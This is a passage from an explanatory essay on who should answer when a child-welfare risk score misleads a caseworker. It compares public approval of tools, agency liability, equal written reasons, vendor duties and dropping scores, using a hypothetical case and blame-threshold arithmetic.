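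In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can refuse approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

This proposal is attractive because, after a mistake, people would ask why the agency expected staff to catch it. Green contrasts this with a case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

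In the case of the girl's family, the agency could have included absent parents in its practice files. If caseworkers noticed the problem in 60 files out of 100, the agency would know that its staff miss about four in ten such errors, and it could hardly treat one caseworker's failure as a personal lapse. Green would not make the caseworker immune, but her accountability would depend on whether the agency should have been using the tool and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checking it expected.

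Laboratory tests have limits, though. Participants have no backlog of cases and are not worrying about a recent child death. Effects can also fade, as they did in the large western county that tested scores in morning meetings. Allegheny's software fault came from live databases, so caseworkers could have passed every test on practice files before the launch without exposing the fault.

The best evidence may also be impossible to get before a tool is used. The Colorado trial with hospital records is the strongest sign that a score can make children safer, and it depended on an agency showing scores to teams handling real families. A strict ban on use before proof would have prevented the trial. Green's scheme could allow a small, publicly approved trial after promising laboratory results, but the families in it would bear the risk of a tool not yet known to be useful.

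Public approval creates a further risk for the caseworker, because a score of 19 looks more authoritative once a council has voted for a tested tool, and overriding it may look worse. The council may also represent voters who are mostly middle-class and whose records rarely raise anyone's score.

### Making the agency answer for the outcome

Another approach is to hold the agency responsible for what happens to the child, and to protect any caseworker who recorded an honest reason for her decision. Wagner points to European aviation, where a 2014 regulation calls for a "just culture". Under it, airlines and regulators should not punish front-line staff for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but should not tolerate gross negligence or willful violations.

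In the girl's case, the proposal would protect a caseworker who wrote, "No contact with father since 2022, confirmed by school," but not one who invented the phone call. If the boyfriend later hurt the girl, the agency would owe the family compensation and its director would have to explain the decision to elected officials. Illinois already protects honest investigators from lawsuits and prosecution. The proposal would add protection from dismissal and discipline, which caseworkers may have more reason to fear.

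Staff who don't expect punishment are more likely to report mistakes, including the tool's. Liability would also rest with an organization that can change the tool, the staffing and the rules.

The protection has to be designed carefully. If it reduces r from 20 to 5, the caseworker's threshold rises from about 5 to 17 percent, which lets her close the girl's report. If it covers only overrides and reduces r to 0.5, her threshold rises to 67 percent, which gives her an incentive to override almost any score if she can write a plausible sentence to justify it.

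Protecting honest investigations as well would correct that. If the blame for both errors falls by the same proportion, the threshold doesn't move, because it depends only on the ratio of one blame to the other. But with less blame to fear, a caseworker who also cares about the child is freer to do what she thinks is best.

A larger difficulty is that the agency has its own reasons to be defensive. If the public hears only about the deaths, a director who answers for outcomes will want staff to investigate every case that scores 19. So the agency would also have to answer for needless investigations, for instance by publishing how often visits prompted by a high score find nothing. The agency might also prefer to have less information. Some leaders and developers told Kawakami and colleagues in 2023 that attorneys had advised against building a new tool because someone could use its output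 against the agency in a lawsuit.

It is also unclear who "the agency" is. Sattlegger and colleagues argue that only human beings can be morally responsible, so an organization's responsibility has to rest with the officials who act for it. If no officials are named, taxpayers would pay the compensation and nobody would have to change anything.

### Requiring the same reasons either way

In Allegheny County, only overrides needed a written explanation. An agency could instead require a short explanation whether the caseworker follows or overrides the score. She would write down what in the report supports her decision and what she made of the score.

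This has a precise effect on the blame calculation. Let c again be the burden of writing the explanation. It now falls on both choices, so she closes the report when

p × r + c < (1 − p) + c, or equivalently p < 1/(1 + r).

The burden cancels out, so with r = 5 and c = 0.5 her threshold returns from 8 percent to 17 percent. The rule does not change r, so a caseworker who expects twenty times as much blame for a missed harm as for an unnecessary investigation will still investigate the girl's family.

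Having to explain an investigation could still make the caseworker reconsider it, because a reason like "I am sending an investigator because of a man who left four years ago" looks weak on paper. If 30 out of 200 explanations mentioned an absent parent, the designers would know to check how the score treats absent parents, and the agency would have a record of doubtful investigations as well as doubtful overrides.

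But staff can satisfy the rule without thinking. "High score and family history indicate risk" would fit almost any family with a score of 19, so the agency would have to require a reason other than the score. Three minutes of writing would also lengthen a 12-minute discussion by a quarter, and staff would probably take some of that time from the discussion itself.

There is little evidence that written reasons improve decisions. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. There is more evidence for asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's advice, which improved results in some experiments. Douglas County did this, though its teams rarely changed their minds after seeing the advice.

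### Putting duties on designers and vendors

Only the designers can change how a model treats every absent father. A contract could require them to leave out the records of a parent who has no contact with the child, or to show the score with and without those records. It could also give outside auditors access to the model and make the vendor pay for certain errors.

Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026) describes a framework published in October 2026 by Aislinn Conrad, a social work professor at the University of Iowa and former child protection investigator. Conrad recommends that agencies audit an AI system for fairness before they use it and regularly afterward. She also recommends that families be told why an algorithm flagged them and be able to contest the decision. In her view, agencies should use AI to find people housing,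 childcare and services, not to watch them more closely. Iowa's child welfare agency began developing a new AI-based information system with Google in February 2026.

The right to contest would bring in the girl's mother, the one person certain to know about the father. It has a practical limit at the hotline, however, because telling a family about a report before deciding whether to visit could warn someone who is hurting a child. The mother would therefore probably learn the reason only after the investigator had come, when she could no longer prevent a needless visit but could still correct the record for next time.

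Agencies may not have the bargaining power to impose such duties. Staff at a city agency told Kawakami and colleagues about a tool for rating road conditions that seemed to favor wealthy neighborhoods. When they asked the vendor to explain, it refused, saying the information was proprietary. They found it hard to know what a contract should demand before the tool existed, and feared that vendors would sell to less demanding customers instead. One participant had heard from companies that "it is not profitable to be ethical". Participants wanted federal requirements that vendors could not escape by changing customers, and one suggested making vendors fully or partly liable in lawsuits.

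*Administration by algorithm* (Bannister and Connolly, 2020) describes a case in Houston, where the school district used a vendor's system to help decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. No employee could explain the system's results, even under legal pressure, and the vendor would not let experts examine it. An agency that signs a contract after such a system is in place has little leverage.

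Auditors might not consider it an error to include the father's records. Some absent fathers come back, and a father's addiction may be evidence of what a family has been through. If including such records makes predictions slightly more accurate across thousands of families, the designers can defend using them, even though this father's records are misleading about this girl.

Making vendors liable could also push caseworkers to follow scores they should override. A vendor might agree to pay only when staff had followed its score, much as a manufacturer's warranty lapses when the owner alters the product. The agency's lawyers would then want caseworkers to follow the score. An agency that builds its own model has no vendor to hold to a contract, so independent auditors matter more.

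### Doing without the score

Some critics think agencies should not use these scores at all. Family-rights advocates object to officials judging parents on records the parents cannot see or challenge. Abolitionists such as the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts regard the child welfare system itself as a way of policing poor and Black families, and want to replace it with direct support.

Green gives one of the better arguments for banning all government algorithms, though without calling for such a ban. Even perfect human oversight only corrects inaccurate or biased recommendations. If the harm is that a tool expands surveillance of poor families, catching its errors doesn't help, and good oversight makes it harder to argue for removing the tool. On this view, the girl may need a coat and a reliable way to get to school, and her father's jail record is irrelevant to those needs.

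People inside agencies disagree about this too. One leader told Kawakami and colleagues about a director who had stopped a tool before it went into use. The director, who belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had once come to the attention of child services, doubted that an algorithm would have helped. The leader thought it would have, by giving the family a very low score.

The main weakness of abandoning scores is that someone still has to choose which reports to investigate. Before Allegheny had its tool, screeners often investigated reports that the model would have ranked low and closed ones it would have ranked high. They could also open the father's records and draw the same mistaken conclusion. If the Colorado hospital results hold up, removing a score would leave some children less safe. Abolitionists can reply that better support would prevent more harm than better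 screening, but an agency that drops its score without adding that support gets neither benefit.

### Who would answer for the girl's case

The table applies each proposal on its own. "Harm" means that the boyfriend injures the girl after the caseworker closes the report.

| Proposal | She investigates, and the girl was safe | She investigates, and the girl was in danger | She closes the report, and the girl was safe | She closes the report, and harm follows |
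|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, time and training | She answers to her supervisor for relying on records she could see were irrelevant. | Nobody answers, and the misleading score goes unnoticed. | She answers to her supervisor for the override, but only until it is approved. | She answers to her supervisor, reviewers and possibly a court for an informed override. |
| Institutional oversight | Agency leaders answer to the council if they never tested cases like this one. | Leaders still have to report the weakness if monitoring finds it. | Leaders account to the council for overrides in general. | Leaders answer to the council for adopting the tool. She answers to them for what tests showed staff could do. |
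| Agency answers for outcomes | The agency answers to the mother for the needless visit. | The agency can take credit for the outcome. | Nobody has to answer, and her reason stays on file. | The agency answers to the girl and the public. The caseworker answers to the agency only for dishonesty or gross negligence. |
| Equal written reasons | She answers to her supervisor for her reason to investigate. | Her supervisor can see whether she relied on the report or only on the score. | She answers to her supervisor for her reason to close. | She and the supervisor answer to reviewers, who can judge the reason she gave at the time. |
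| Duties on designers | The designer answers to the agency if the contract excluded absent parents. The agency answers to the mother. | The designer still owes the agency a correction. | The agency can send the designer her override as an error report. | The designer answers for the misleading score, but she and her supervisor answer for closing the report. |
| No score | She answers to her supervisor for how she judged the teacher's report. | Nobody has to answer. | Nobody has to answer. | She answers to her supervisor and reviewers for misjudging the report, but not for ignoring a score. |

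### Whether the dilemma disappears or moves

Abandoning the score is the only way to remove the choice between following and overriding it, but the caseworker still has to risk either a needless investigation or a missed harm. Among the proposals that keep the score, holding the agency responsible comes closest to removing the dilemma, provided that caseworkers are protected when they make honest mistakes of either kind. The director then faces the conflict instead of the caseworker, and has the authority to address it.

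Institutional oversight gives the caseworker only a partial and uncertain defense, because someone must still decide how much checking was reasonable. Requiring her to give equal reasons for following or overriding a score removes the extra burden of disagreeing, but not the rest of the dilemma. Duties on designers may reduce the number of misleading scores, but they don't help her when she encounters one. Better training and explanations make it fairer to blame her, but that won't reassure her if she expects the blame to fall unevenly.

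Several of these proposals can also encourage decisions for the wrong reasons. A caseworker may follow the score without thinking if training treats doubt as ignorance, or if a vendor pays only when she follows it. If she is protected only when she overrides, she may do that without thinking too. Wagner's test also creates a temptation to override, because he takes regular disagreement with a machine as a sign that the human has real authority. Green objects that a tool needing frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn. Wagner and Kuebler (2025) have since called for arrangements that go beyond simple "human approval" and let people and systems make up for each other's weaknesses, which an override count cannot measure.

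Any proposal that keeps supervisor approval passes part of the caseworker's dilemma to the supervisor. If serious harm follows one in 100 approved overrides and each caseworker overrides 12 high scores a year, a caseworker has about an 11 percent chance of at least one such case in a year. A supervisor who approves the overrides of eight caseworkers has about a 62 percent chance. She therefore has more to fear from a year's approvals than any of her staff, and she has usually not spoken to the person who reported the concern. She is likely to refuse some overrides that a well-informed caseworker would have been right to make.
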